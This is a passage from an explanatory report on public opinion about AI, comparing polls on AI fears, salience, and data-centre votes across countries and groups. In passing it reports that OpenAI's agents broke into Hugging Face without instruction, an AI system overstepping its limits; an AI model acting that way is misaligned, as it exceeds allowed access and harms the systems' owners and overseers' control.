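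Neither party has yet claimed concern about AI as its issue. The Associated Press poll found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, although 67 per cent disapproved of how Trump was handling it. In Gallup's survey, Republicans were still the most likely to trust businesses with AI, but the share who did fell from 41 to 35 per cent in a year, the largest drop of any political group.

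### Sex, education and income

The next table shows responses to Quinnipiac University's question about daily life in the first two polls of the series. The April 2025 figures come from the first release. The groups overlap, so one person can appear in several rows.

| Group | More harm than good, April 2025 | More harm than good, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 37% | 49% |
| Women | 51% | 61% |
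| Four-year college degree | 36% | 51% |
| No four-year degree | 48% | 58% |
| Republicans | 46% | 52% |
| Democrats | 50% | 59% |
| Independents | 41% | 58% |
| Household income below $50,000 | 59% | 60% |
| Household income above $200,000 | 30% | 41% |

Women were more pessimistic than men in both years, by at least 12 points. The difference was smaller in the Wisconsin survey, where 51 per cent of women and 45 per cent of men thought AI was very or extremely risky for society. In Quinnipiac's polls, men were more likely to say they knew a great deal about AI, so the difference is not simply due to women being more familiar with the risks.

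Concern about AI varies less with education than it did. In 2025, graduates were 12 points less likely than other people to expect more harm, but in 2026 they were only 7 points less likely. In the Wisconsin survey, 48 or 49 per cent of people at every level of education saw a high risk to society. Graduates do seem more likely to see a benefit alongside the risk, a pattern Research!America has also found.

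The widest gap is between rich and poor. The poorest households were about as pessimistic in 2025 as in 2026, so the national rise in pessimism must have come mainly from people with more money. Households with incomes above $200,000 remained the least worried. They were the only group in Quinnipiac's published breakdown for March 2026 in which optimists outnumbered pessimists, by 52 to 41 per cent. Few respondents have incomes that high, so their exact figures are unreliable, but the difference between them and the poorest is too large to dismiss.

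This may help explain why people who follow AI closely were surprised by the polls of 2023. Investors, executives and well-paid journalists spend much of their time with other high earners, the Americans least likely to share the general pessimism. They could easily have concluded from the people they knew that few people worried about AI. This explanation is speculative, but unlike a preference cascade, it doesn't require anyone to have hidden their views.

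### Knowledge and use of AI

People who know more about AI tend to be both more hopeful and more worried. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50 per cent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31 per cent of those who said they knew hardly anything. Yet the first group was also four times as likely to be very excited about AI, and less likely to expect it to do more harm than good (54 per cent, compared with 61 per cent). *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier surveys and similarly found that people who understood more about AI were often more optimistic, but could be more concerned about certain risks.

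These figures depend on people's own accounts of what they know, which may be inaccurate. Asking how often people use AI partly avoids this problem. In April 2026, Chapman University's annual survey of American fears found that 55 per cent of people who never used AI tools were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm politics. The figure was 46 per cent among those who used them at least weekly, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek report on the survey.

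The difference could arise because worried people avoid AI, rather than because trying it reassures them. The national trend also counts against the idea that people will stop worrying once they try AI. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 per cent between April 2025 and March 2026, while the share expecting more harm rose by 11 points. If using AI does reassure people, something else outweighed that effect during the year.

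### Other countries

Americans are more concerned about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries that Pew surveyed in 2025 (Faverio and Kikuchi 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*). The United States and Italy had the highest figures, with half of adults more concerned than excited. Australia, Brazil and Greece were close behind. The figure was about a third in the typical country and only 16 per cent in South Korea.

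A much larger survey found a similar pattern before ChatGPT existed. Gallup carries out the World Risk Poll for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. In 2019 Gallup asked people in 142 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm their country over the next 20 years. The share expecting mostly harm was 47 per cent in North America, 49 per cent in Latin America and the Caribbean, and only 11 per cent in East Asia.

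Views vary a good deal across Europe. The survey company Trend interviewed 1,002 Bulgarians face to face between 12 and 18 October 2026. According to Nova's *76% от българите очакват изкуственият интелект да промени живота и работата им* (2026), 32 per cent expected AI to bring more risks than benefits, 23 per cent expected more benefits and 32 per cent expected about equal amounts of each. An AI trade fair paid for the poll, but the results show no obvious bias, as they were hardly flattering to the industry. Only 15 per cent of Bulgarians named the loss of human control over important decisions among their greatest worries, while 44 per cent named job losses.

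Russians seem more worried about control, at least when asked about it directly. The research company Russian Field polled 1,800 adults online between 3 and 6 November 2026, asking whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 18 per cent thought the fears definitely justified and 41 per cent mostly justified. Among those over 60, 68 per cent called the fears justified, compared with 49 per cent of those under 30. Monmouth found a similar difference by age among Americans in 2023.

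The Bulgarian and Russian results are less contradictory than they look. Bulgarian respondents weighed loss of control against unemployment and false information, while the Russian poll asked about no other danger. A Bulgarian could think the fear of losing control entirely justified and still worry more about losing her job.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, compared people's preferences for AI rules across countries. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person saw pairs of hypothetical rules and picked the one they preferred from each pair. The rules differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, who would enforce them, and whether they were national or international. Because these features varied at random, the researchers could measure how much each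 one affected people's choices.

Overall, a rule that put safety first was 12 percentage points more likely to win than one that put innovation first. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. In China it was too small for the researchers to be confident it existed. If Chinese people had no preference, a sample would still show a difference at least this large about 7 per cent of the time, and researchers usually want that chance to be below 5 per cent.

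Yet China was also among the countries where people most strongly agreed that AI needs regulation. Chinese respondents seem to want the state to control AI but not to slow innovation. Bulgarians, too, can want control without being especially pessimistic. Thirty-six per cent favoured strict limits even if these held back technological progress, and another 37 per cent wanted moderate regulation of the riskiest uses.

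### Why concern is lower in much of Asia

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India favour innovation because both countries have large AI sectors and are at earlier stages of economic development, which makes growth more important to people there. Someone whose family became much richer as new technology spread has good reason to expect further gains. A 2025 study of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG fits this explanation. About three in five people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with two in five in advanced ones.

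But economic development can be only part of the answer. South Korea is rich and had the lowest level of concern in Pew's survey, while Brazil is much poorer and about half of Brazilians were mainly concerned.

Trust in government may be another part of the explanation. In Pew's 25-country survey, 89 per cent of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44 per cent of Americans. People who expect the authorities to prevent the worst uses of a technology have less reason to fear it. This would also explain how Chinese respondents could strongly support regulation and still be relaxed about innovation.

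Some of the difference between China and the United States may not be real. The figures Sacks cited, 83 and 39 per cent, came from an online survey by Ipsos, which cautions that its respondents in China, India and several other countries are more urban, educated and wealthy than the general population. In the United States, high earners are the most optimistic group, so a Chinese sample with too many high earners could make the country look more hopeful than it is. Chinese people may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes.

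Neither problem is likely to explain the whole gap. The World Risk Poll mostly used telephone and face-to-face interviews and still found far less pessimism in East Asia than in North America. South Koreans can criticise their government freely, and most are online.

The claim that most people fear AI is fairly well supported in some places and unsupported in others. In Public First's six-country poll, majorities in France, Germany and Spain also saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. This worry is therefore common outside the English-speaking world, although all six countries are rich and Western. The Russian poll covers a poorer country, but its question was about control and did not mention human survival.

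There is much less evidence about public opinion in most of Asia and Africa. Dreksler and colleagues found that surveys of opinion on AI starkly under-represented the Global South, and warned against applying results from North America and Europe elsewhere. Concern among most Americans and Europeans doesn't show that most people worldwide are concerned, especially since China and India, where people are often more optimistic about AI, have about a third of the world's population.

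## Whether the public fears the same dangers as the advocates

People who hold a third view accept that most Americans are worried about AI, but deny that this worry gives AI safety advocates much support. They think the public mainly fears losing their jobs, falling for a scam, believing something false or paying more for electricity. A bookkeeper who expects software to replace her may tell a pollster that AI does more harm than good without having thought about human extinction. Adelstein said something similar when he denied that rich donors had manufactured the public's unease. Some of the best evidence for the third view comes from campaigners who take extinction risk seriously themselves.

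### The case for talking about jobs and children

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) argues that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise the public, and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. Both lead authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI. They want governments to reduce the risk of catastrophe, so they have no obvious reason to understate how many people share their fear.

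They think three psychological barriers get in the way. One is that people avoid reminders of their own death. According to terror management theory, a body of psychology research, people reminded of their death become defensive and cling harder to their existing beliefs. A title such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may therefore catch people's attention and then lead them to dismiss the warning.

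People also underestimate exponential growth. If the lilies on a pond double in area every day and cover it completely on day 30, they cover only about 3 per cent of it on day 25, when few visitors would see a problem. Someone who underestimates this kind of growth will find it hard to believe that an AI system could quickly improve itself from harmless to uncontrollable.

The last barrier to public fear of superintelligence is the self-reference effect, people's tendency to engage more with information they can relate to their own lives. Most people know someone who has lost a job, so they can relate to that danger more easily than to being killed by a superintelligence, which has not happened to anyone.

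Nuclear war is a counterexample, since it had killed no one in America when large crowds marched in New York for a nuclear freeze. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people in the early 1980s had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that many millions remembered the bombing of other cities in the Second World War.

An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Respondents could not call everything important, so acquiescence bias was not a problem.

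Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, although they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. People in focus groups cared deeply about jobs, but they rarely thought of losing one as a political matter, and many felt it was up to them to retrain.

This is good evidence about which messages campaigners should use but weaker evidence about what people fear, because the researchers wanted to know what would make someone sign a petition or contact a representative. The format also measures only relative appeal, so extinction could have come last even if every respondent found it frightening. Each theme had three messages, so one clumsy message could pull down a theme's average. This happened to mental health, where a line about an AI therapist did far worse than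 the other two. The respondents also answered nine months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60 per cent of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI. In their own survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States, 57 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships. By these figures, fear of losing control is about as common as fear for jobs, but it hasn't produced a mass movement.

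### Rankings of specific fears

Four American surveys show how public fear of extinction or loss of control compares with fear of other dangers. In August 2025, Reuters and Ipsos asked 4,446 adults how concerned they were about several problems, as Davis (2025) reported in *Over 70% of Americans Fear AI Replacing Jobs*. The Daily Star's *US adults fear AI could steal jobs, Reuters poll shows* gives the main results. In October 2026, ABC News and its partners asked about a similar range of dangers and whether each was a high risk.

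Between December 2025 and February 2026, the polling firm JL Partners asked more than 3,000 people to name their three greatest concerns, according to *America's AI Fears Exposed* (2026). *Study Report*, written by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, describes the smallest survey, which covers the most dangers. In October 2025, 403 people rated 16 concerns from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned").

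| Survey | Most common or strongest fears | Extinction or loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| ABC News | High risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), of many jobs disappearing (65%), of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62%) and of greater economic inequality (54%) | High risk of human extinction (33%) |
| Reuters and Ipsos | Concern about political chaos (77%) and permanent job losses (71%) | Concern about uncontrollable consequences (67%) |
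| JL Partners | Fraud (37%), inaccurate information from chatbots (32%) and surveillance (28%) among the top three concerns | No published figure |
| Clearer Thinking | Misinformation came first, then scams and manipulation, then authoritarian control | Ceding control to AI came 7th, superintelligence 13th |

The table partly supports the third view. Extinction is at the bottom of ABC's list, 21 points below inequality, and superintelligence is near the bottom of Clearer Thinking's. Fraud, by contrast, is familiar to most people. CBS News' *9 in 10 Americans have encountered a cyber scam* reports that figure from Consumer Reports. The FBI counted nearly $900 million in losses from AI-related crime in a single year. Hürriyet's *Yapay zeka korkusu büyüyor*, a Turkish report on the JL Partners poll, notes that fraud worried twice as many people as political bias in AI did.

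Despite its low rank, superintelligence still had an average rating above 2, or "somewhat concerned", as did every other item except the possibility that AI systems themselves might suffer. Many items in the middle and lower part of the list had ratings too close together to rank reliably. Reuters and Ipsos found that more people were concerned about uncontrollable consequences than about AI's use of electricity (61 per cent), although "uncontrollable consequences" is vague enough to include a stock market crash.

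People don't seem to worry mainly about themselves, either. In the Clearer Thinking study, 43 per cent were more concerned about AI's effects on society than about its effects on their own lives, and only 2.4 per cent were more concerned about themselves. Similarly, Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that in Chapman University's 2026 survey of American fears, AI harming the political process and AI hurting the economy both ranked well above AI replacing people at work. This complicates the argument from the self-reference effect, because people can evidently worry without a personal stake, although they may still need one before they will campaign.

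Advocates share several of the public's top fears. Amodei's January essay covered repression by autocratic states, which is close to the authoritarian control that came third in the Clearer Thinking study. ABC's question about AI hacking secure systems is harder to classify. Some respondents were probably thinking of criminals using AI, but others may have been thinking of OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. The 73 per cent may therefore include both people who fear misuse and people who fear loss of control.

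The item about losing the ability to make decisions is also ambiguous. It could describe a society that has handed its government over to machines, or a student who can't write an essay without a chatbot. Only the first resembles what advocates mean by loss of control.

Republicans and Democrats differ more on some of these dangers than on others. Most Republicans and most Democrats told ABC there was a high risk of hacking and of job losses. On extinction, 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk. The gap was nearly twice as wide on inequality, where 66 per cent of Democrats and 36 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk. Republicans are generally less troubled by inequality whatever its cause, so the wider gap may have little to do with their view of AI.

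### Harm by people and harm by autonomous agents

In September 2026 Quinnipiac University asked Americans which concerned them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two per cent chose humans and 33 per cent chose agents. Another 2 per cent volunteered that neither would harm humanity, and 12 per cent gave no opinion.

The question forced people to choose one danger, so the third of Americans who chose autonomous systems may not be the only ones who share the advocates' fear of them. Someone who worries more about people misusing AI can still worry about AI acting on its own. When CBS News asked about the two dangers separately that month, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use models to harm others. Misuse was the greater concern in both polls, but the CBS results show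 that many people fear both.

Quinnipiac's 33 per cent matches the 33 per cent in ABC's poll who saw a high risk of extinction, but the two groups needn't be the same people. A loss of control might do only limited damage, and misuse could in principle kill nearly everyone.

Many people also fear large-scale misuse. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) describes a Gallup survey in which nearly nine in ten adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. Forty-three per cent thought it very likely. In the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

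Many advocates worry about such weapons too, but so do generals, and banks worry about fraud, and neither group is called a fringe. Advocates such as Soares differ in believing that AI systems could escape human control and kill everyone, even if nobody intended it. Public fear of hackers and foreign armies does not directly support that belief.

### Whether the fears compete

The third view would be stronger if fears about AI competed, so that people who worried about jobs worried little about extinction. Critics of AI safety advocates have often claimed the reverse, that fear of extinction distracts people from present harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that people should stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already causing problems. A week later, the Washington Post traced the fear of extinction to thought experiments "at the fringes of tech culture", as *Big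 bang, low bar* recounts.

Rethink Priorities tested whether the public divides in this way. In its Pulse survey of early 2025, about 2,800 American adults rated their agreement with several stances on AI on a scale from −3 to +3. In *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*, Jamie Elsey and David Moss (2025) estimated that agreement averaged 1.4 for a statement of concern about biased algorithms and privacy, and 1.2 for one about severe dangers. Agreement that developers should speed up and focus on the benefits averaged −0.3.

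People who agreed with one statement about risk tended to agree with the others. Even those who agreed that present ethical problems deserved more attention than speculative ones, a statement that averaged 1.0, were more likely to accept warnings of severe danger, although logically they should have been less receptive to them. Agreement with the ethical concerns was higher when the statement left out the comparison with speculative risks, which suggests that most people did not want to choose between the two.

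Some of this pattern could come from acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with any statement. But people with that bias would also agree that developers should speed up, and people who agreed with speeding up tended to agree less about the risks. The warnings therefore seem to share some real content, or at least a common mood.

The Clearer Thinking study found the same thing with a larger set of 16 concerns. All of them were positively correlated with each other, with an average correlation of 0.48, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A single underlying factor, which Travis M. interprets as overall concern about AI, accounted for about half of the variation in people's answers.

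*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) used experiments to test how people respond to warnings about AI, which correlations can't show. The three experiments, run in 2024, included 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to read five news headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ only in topic. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later experiments they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much those outcomes would matter.

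Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. It also did not recur in the third and largest experiment, so it was probably due to chance.

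Hoes, who was not trying to help the advocates, announced the study by saying that people prioritise current threats over "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* calls the phrase obnoxious but welcomes the finding. Gilardi said in University of Zurich news that public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

The results also count against part of the argument from psychological barriers. If most people dismissed reminders of death, headlines about catastrophe should have had no effect or the opposite effect. But the effect was modest, and the researchers had asked participants to read the headlines, which people could skip outside an experiment.

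The experiments do not settle whether talk of extinction distracts institutions, as distinct from individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and mentions funding, expertise and regulators' attention as areas where distraction could still occur. For example, a congressional subcommittee with time for one hearing has to choose between deepfakes and superintelligence, even though a voter can worry about both.

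Some critics suggest that talk of extinction worsens AI's present harms indirectly, by making AI sound powerful and so attracting investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds this unconvincing because ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear, and because more investment wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from dealing with the harms.

These findings both support and weaken the third view. The bookkeeper who fears for her job is more likely than a colleague who likes AI to fear extinction as well, so economic worries do not rule out larger ones. CBS also found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other respects. But if a general unease accounts for half of the variation in people's answers, their answers about extinction may partly express that unease. Some people who tell a pollster that AI could end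 humanity may simply dislike AI, and might answer differently if their jobs felt safe.

### Fears that most Americans share

Besides fearing misuse, most Americans share the advocates' belief that nobody is supervising AI properly. In a Reuters and Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September 2026, 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Quinnipiac University found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 per cent who had none.

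Most people don't expect the government to make up for this. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that in a May poll, before the summer's incidents, two-thirds thought government policy would probably or certainly not ensure that people use AI appropriately. Respondents could have been thinking of deepfakes or layoffs, so these polls show broad distrust but not what people want supervision to prevent. Still, Coxon's posts reached a public that mostly distrusted the companies he accused.

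How many people fear losing control of AI depends on how strongly the question is worded. A majority worries that AI models will harm people by acting on their own, but only a third fears autonomous agents more than human wrongdoers. Only a minority thinks AI is likely to cause human extinction.

How much the public's fears overlap with the advocates' therefore depends on the advocate. Most Americans would share the fears about hacking and weapons that Gunasekaran voiced at the picnic, but far fewer would share those in Soares's book.

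## How much AI matters to people compared with other issues

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. People can tell a pollster that they fear AI and still hardly ever think about it. For example, AI has low salience for a voter who tells Quinnipiac that she is very concerned about AI's threat to human survival but chooses a senator based on petrol prices. If most people who share the AI safety advocates' fear are like her, a critic can say that the advocates are still unusual because they put AI first.

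### Three ways to measure salience

The simplest method is to ask people to rate each issue separately. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports the share of registered voters who called each of 16 issues very important to their vote in the November 2026 congressional elections. AI came 11th, at 44 per cent, and the economy came first, at 84 per cent. Ratings like these tend to be high because a voter can call all 16 issues very important. Democratic voters were more likely than Republican voters to call AI very important (54 per cent against 34 per cent), but this gap may have little to do with AI itself, because *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did.

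Pollsters can instead ask people to choose from a list. When The Argument asked registered voters for their top two issues in early summer 2026, 6 per cent included AI, Jain reports. This format forces people to leave issues out, but the list also reminds them of issues they might have forgotten, and the result depends on which other issues it includes. For example, a voter who fears that AI will take her job may pick "jobs" if it is listed.

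The third method is to ask an open question, without a list of issues. Gallup (2026) asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?", and sorts their answers into categories. Far fewer people name any given issue this way. When Pew asked voters a similar open question about what candidates should discuss, only 29 per cent named the economy, and 9 per cent named ethics in government, the second most common answer, according to Kauno diena's *JAV kadencijos vidurio rinkimai*, a Lithuanian report on the campaign.

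The table compares Pew's ratings with the answers people volunteered in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* in September 2026. The two pollsters' categories match only roughly.

| Issue | Very important to their vote (Pew, registered voters) | Named unprompted as the most important problem (Gallup, adults) |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 84% | 31% (all economic problems) |
| Healthcare | 68% | 3% |
| Immigration | 59% | 10% |
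| Violent crime | 52% | 1% (all crime and violence) |
| Abortion | 46% | 1% |
| Gun policy | 45% | Less than 1% |
| AI | 44% | 1% ("advancement of computers/technology") |
| Environment and climate | 41% | 1% |

Gallup has no separate category for AI, so it may have counted someone who answered "AI is taking our jobs" in the 1 per cent under unemployment. Still, very few people can have named AI.

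Americans named abortion and guns no more often than AI, though they have fought over both for decades and clearly still care about them. An open question shows what comes to mind first, and in September people most often named the government (30 per cent) and the cost of living (13 per cent). Even a war can look minor by this measure. Only 7 per cent of Americans named war in the Middle East, although the United States was fighting Iran. A month later, 47 per cent of registered voters told Gallup that the Iran war was extremely important to their vote, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*.

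This is limited comfort for advocates. Although immigration's rating was only 15 points higher than AI's, about ten times as many people named immigration unprompted. A sizeable group of Americans put immigration first, but no sizeable group put AI first in September 2026.

The question format matters less for the leading issue. Napolitan News Service (2026) has consistently found economic issues at the top, whether it gives respondents a list or asks an open question.

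### Attention to AI during 2026

Before the summer, congressional staff did not expect AI to matter much in the elections. In April, pollsters for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staff which issues would be most important to voters. Only 6 per cent put AI and data centres in the top three, while 93 per cent chose inflation and the cost of living. The Argument's poll a few weeks later suggests that the staff were fairly accurate about public opinion. A member of Congress who listened to them had little electoral reason to meet Soares.

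Attention then rose sharply in September. David Shor, a Democratic pollster whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that AI's salience had grown as much in one week as in the previous year. After that rise, he put AI 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. Mowshowitz, who would welcome more attention to AI, thought its salience was still low.

Shor's figures may help explain why the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good hardly changed in Quinnipiac's polls between March and September. The summer's events could have made people think about AI more often without changing their opinion of it.

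Gallup's series is a poor test of that because interviewing for the September poll apparently began on 1 September, a week before Coxon resigned. Mentions of technology never rose above 1 per cent between March and September.

In October AI was still well behind the cost of living as a public concern. National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* reports a poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which about four in ten registered voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for Congress, compared with eight in ten for lowering living costs. In Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), half of adults were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, while 73 per cent were very concerned about the price of food and consumer goods. About as many were very concerned about unemployment as about AI,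 with 48 per cent very concerned that people who wanted work couldn't find it.

### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won heavily in the US congressional elections of 3 November 2026. Three results seem to conflict about how much AI mattered to voters. In one poll, more than half of voters called data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services, a crucial or major factor in their vote. In another, 1 per cent said AI was what drove their vote. In 40 of 41 local ballot contests, voters took the side opposed to data centres.

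The figure of more than half comes from an exit poll, a survey of people who have just voted or have voted early. Several news organisations share one exit poll by the research company SSRS. In 2025 they were ABC, the Associated Press, CBS, CNN, Fox News and NBC, according to CBS News (2025). In 2026 the outlets described what appears to be the same question in different ways. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* cites NBC's version, in which 23 per cent of voters called "data centers" crucial and 33 per cent called them a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) refers to "AI data centers". A journalist's summary in Townhall's *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning* (2026) gives the same total of 56 per cent for "AI & data centers". All three versions include data centres, so the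 56 per cent can't show how many people voted because of AI.

Voters could call as many issues as they liked crucial or major. In the summary that Townhall reproduces, 90 per cent said this of government corruption, 89 per cent of the cost of living, 74 per cent of the Iran war and 73 per cent of immigration enforcement. Data centres came last, at 56 per cent. On average, voters called nearly four of the five issues crucial or major. CBS News (2026) reports that when voters had to pick their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. The same article covers data centres and AI under "emerging issues".

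Although AI was a low priority for voters, 57 per cent of those in the exit poll said it would mostly hurt society.

The figure of 1 per cent comes from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, called AI "literally the bottom option" among the things that drove people's votes. That question compared AI with everything else on voters' minds. When Cygnal asked instead which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

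In a ballot measure, by contrast, people vote on one proposal by itself. Someone who ranks data centres 15th among her worries can vote against them without giving up anything she cares about more. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Opponents of data centres lost only one of the 41 contests, in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centres and other developments. Talking Points Memo (2026) describes all 40 victories as limits that voters approved, which isn't quite right. The 41 contests weren't a random sample of the country, because people are more likely to organise a vote on data centres where someone wants to build one.

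One voter could easily contribute to all three results. Suppose a man in Michigan votes for a Democrat because groceries cost too much. Further down the ballot, he votes against a data centre planned near his house. He tells the exit pollster that data centres were a major factor because he dislikes that one. When Cygnal calls, he says prices drove his vote.

Most Republicans similarly opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted for Republican candidates, CBS News reports, although Trump strongly supported building more. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026) quotes a prediction made in March by an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group that AI would be "background music" in the campaign, making people more anxious about the economy without dominating the election. The prediction fits these results well.

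Data centres may still have decided some votes. Talking Points Memo reported that in an August survey of 1,000 adults, opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote for Democrats, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But many Democratic candidates campaigned against data centres, so some voters may have chosen the candidate first and then adopted the candidate's view.

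Even if few votes depended on the issue, a politician who supported data centres could lose some and had little hope of winning any. In the Pew Research Center survey, 61 per cent of voters disliked leaders who supported building data centres nearby, and only 8 per cent liked them. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development". Nazzaro and Frazin report that he later said Texas would stop issuing permits for data centres, then lost to a Democrat who had vowed a moratorium on building them.

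### Local costs and fear of AI

People can oppose a data centre without being afraid of AI. In the August survey, 65 per cent of adults opposed data centres in their communities. When researchers asked people to explain their views in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned damage to the environment, such as the use of scarce water, 15 per cent mentioned noise and other effects on their quality of life, and 10 per cent mentioned the cost of electricity and water. Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry. One of them wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment", which is close to what many AI safety advocates want. Most of the reasons people gave, however, would apply equally to a noisy factory that used a lot of water.

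The concern about bills has some basis. GZERO Media reports that American electricity prices rose 6.9 per cent in 2025 and that data centres accounted for about 40 per cent of the growth in demand. Working-class voters also worried about utility costs in a poll for a progressive campaign group, and 60 per cent wanted to pause data centre construction while the effects were studied, according to The New Republic's *Democrats Are Missing a Huge Opportunity to Win Working-Class Voters*.

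However, local effects such as noise and water use probably explain only part of the opposition to data centres. According to City Journal's *Building Public Support for Artificial Intelligence*, an essay by supporters of the technology, about seven in ten Americans oppose a local AI data centre, up more than 30 points in less than a year. That is higher than opposition to a nearby nuclear plant. A typical data centre can't have become that much noisier or started using that much more water in a year, though developers did propose more of them. CBS News also found that voters' opinions of data centres were related to their opinions of AI.

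In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. When he told them that data centres also run Netflix and satellite navigation, they replied that those already worked fine and asked why more should be built. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, thought voters were angry mainly about a world that was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control, rather than anything specific. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thought the local objections were reasonable but that wider anxiety about AI had influenced how people saw the buildings.

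A data centre is also one of the few parts of the AI industry that people can see and vote on, so an accountant who fears that AI will replace her may be able to express that fear by voting against one. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns for safeguards, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represented voters' fears of losing their jobs to AI and paying more for energy, as well as corruption among "Big Tech oligarchs". He did not mention extinction or loss of control, although his group would benefit if the results showed fear of AI itself. The ballot results are strong evidence that people oppose data centres, some evidence that they dislike AI, and hardly any evidence that they fear extinction.

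### Belief without priority

The Argument's poll is harder for advocates to explain, because voters who thought AI would probably end humanity were hardly more likely than other voters to consider it a top issue. Jain reports that 27 per cent of all voters in the poll thought extinction from AI likely, and that 25 per cent thought so but did not rank AI among their top issues. That leaves about 2 per cent who expected extinction and put AI in their top two. So about 7 per cent of those who thought extinction likely ranked AI that high (2 out of 27), compared with 5 or 6 per cent of everyone else (4 out of 73). Rounding could change these shares by a few points.

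One explanation is that many of them barely held the belief. A mother who really expected AI to kill her children would presumably rank it above petrol prices. If a respondent's answer about extinction is unconnected to anything else they think or do, it may be a guess or a way of expressing dislike of AI. This would also help explain why answers about extinction change so much with the question's wording.

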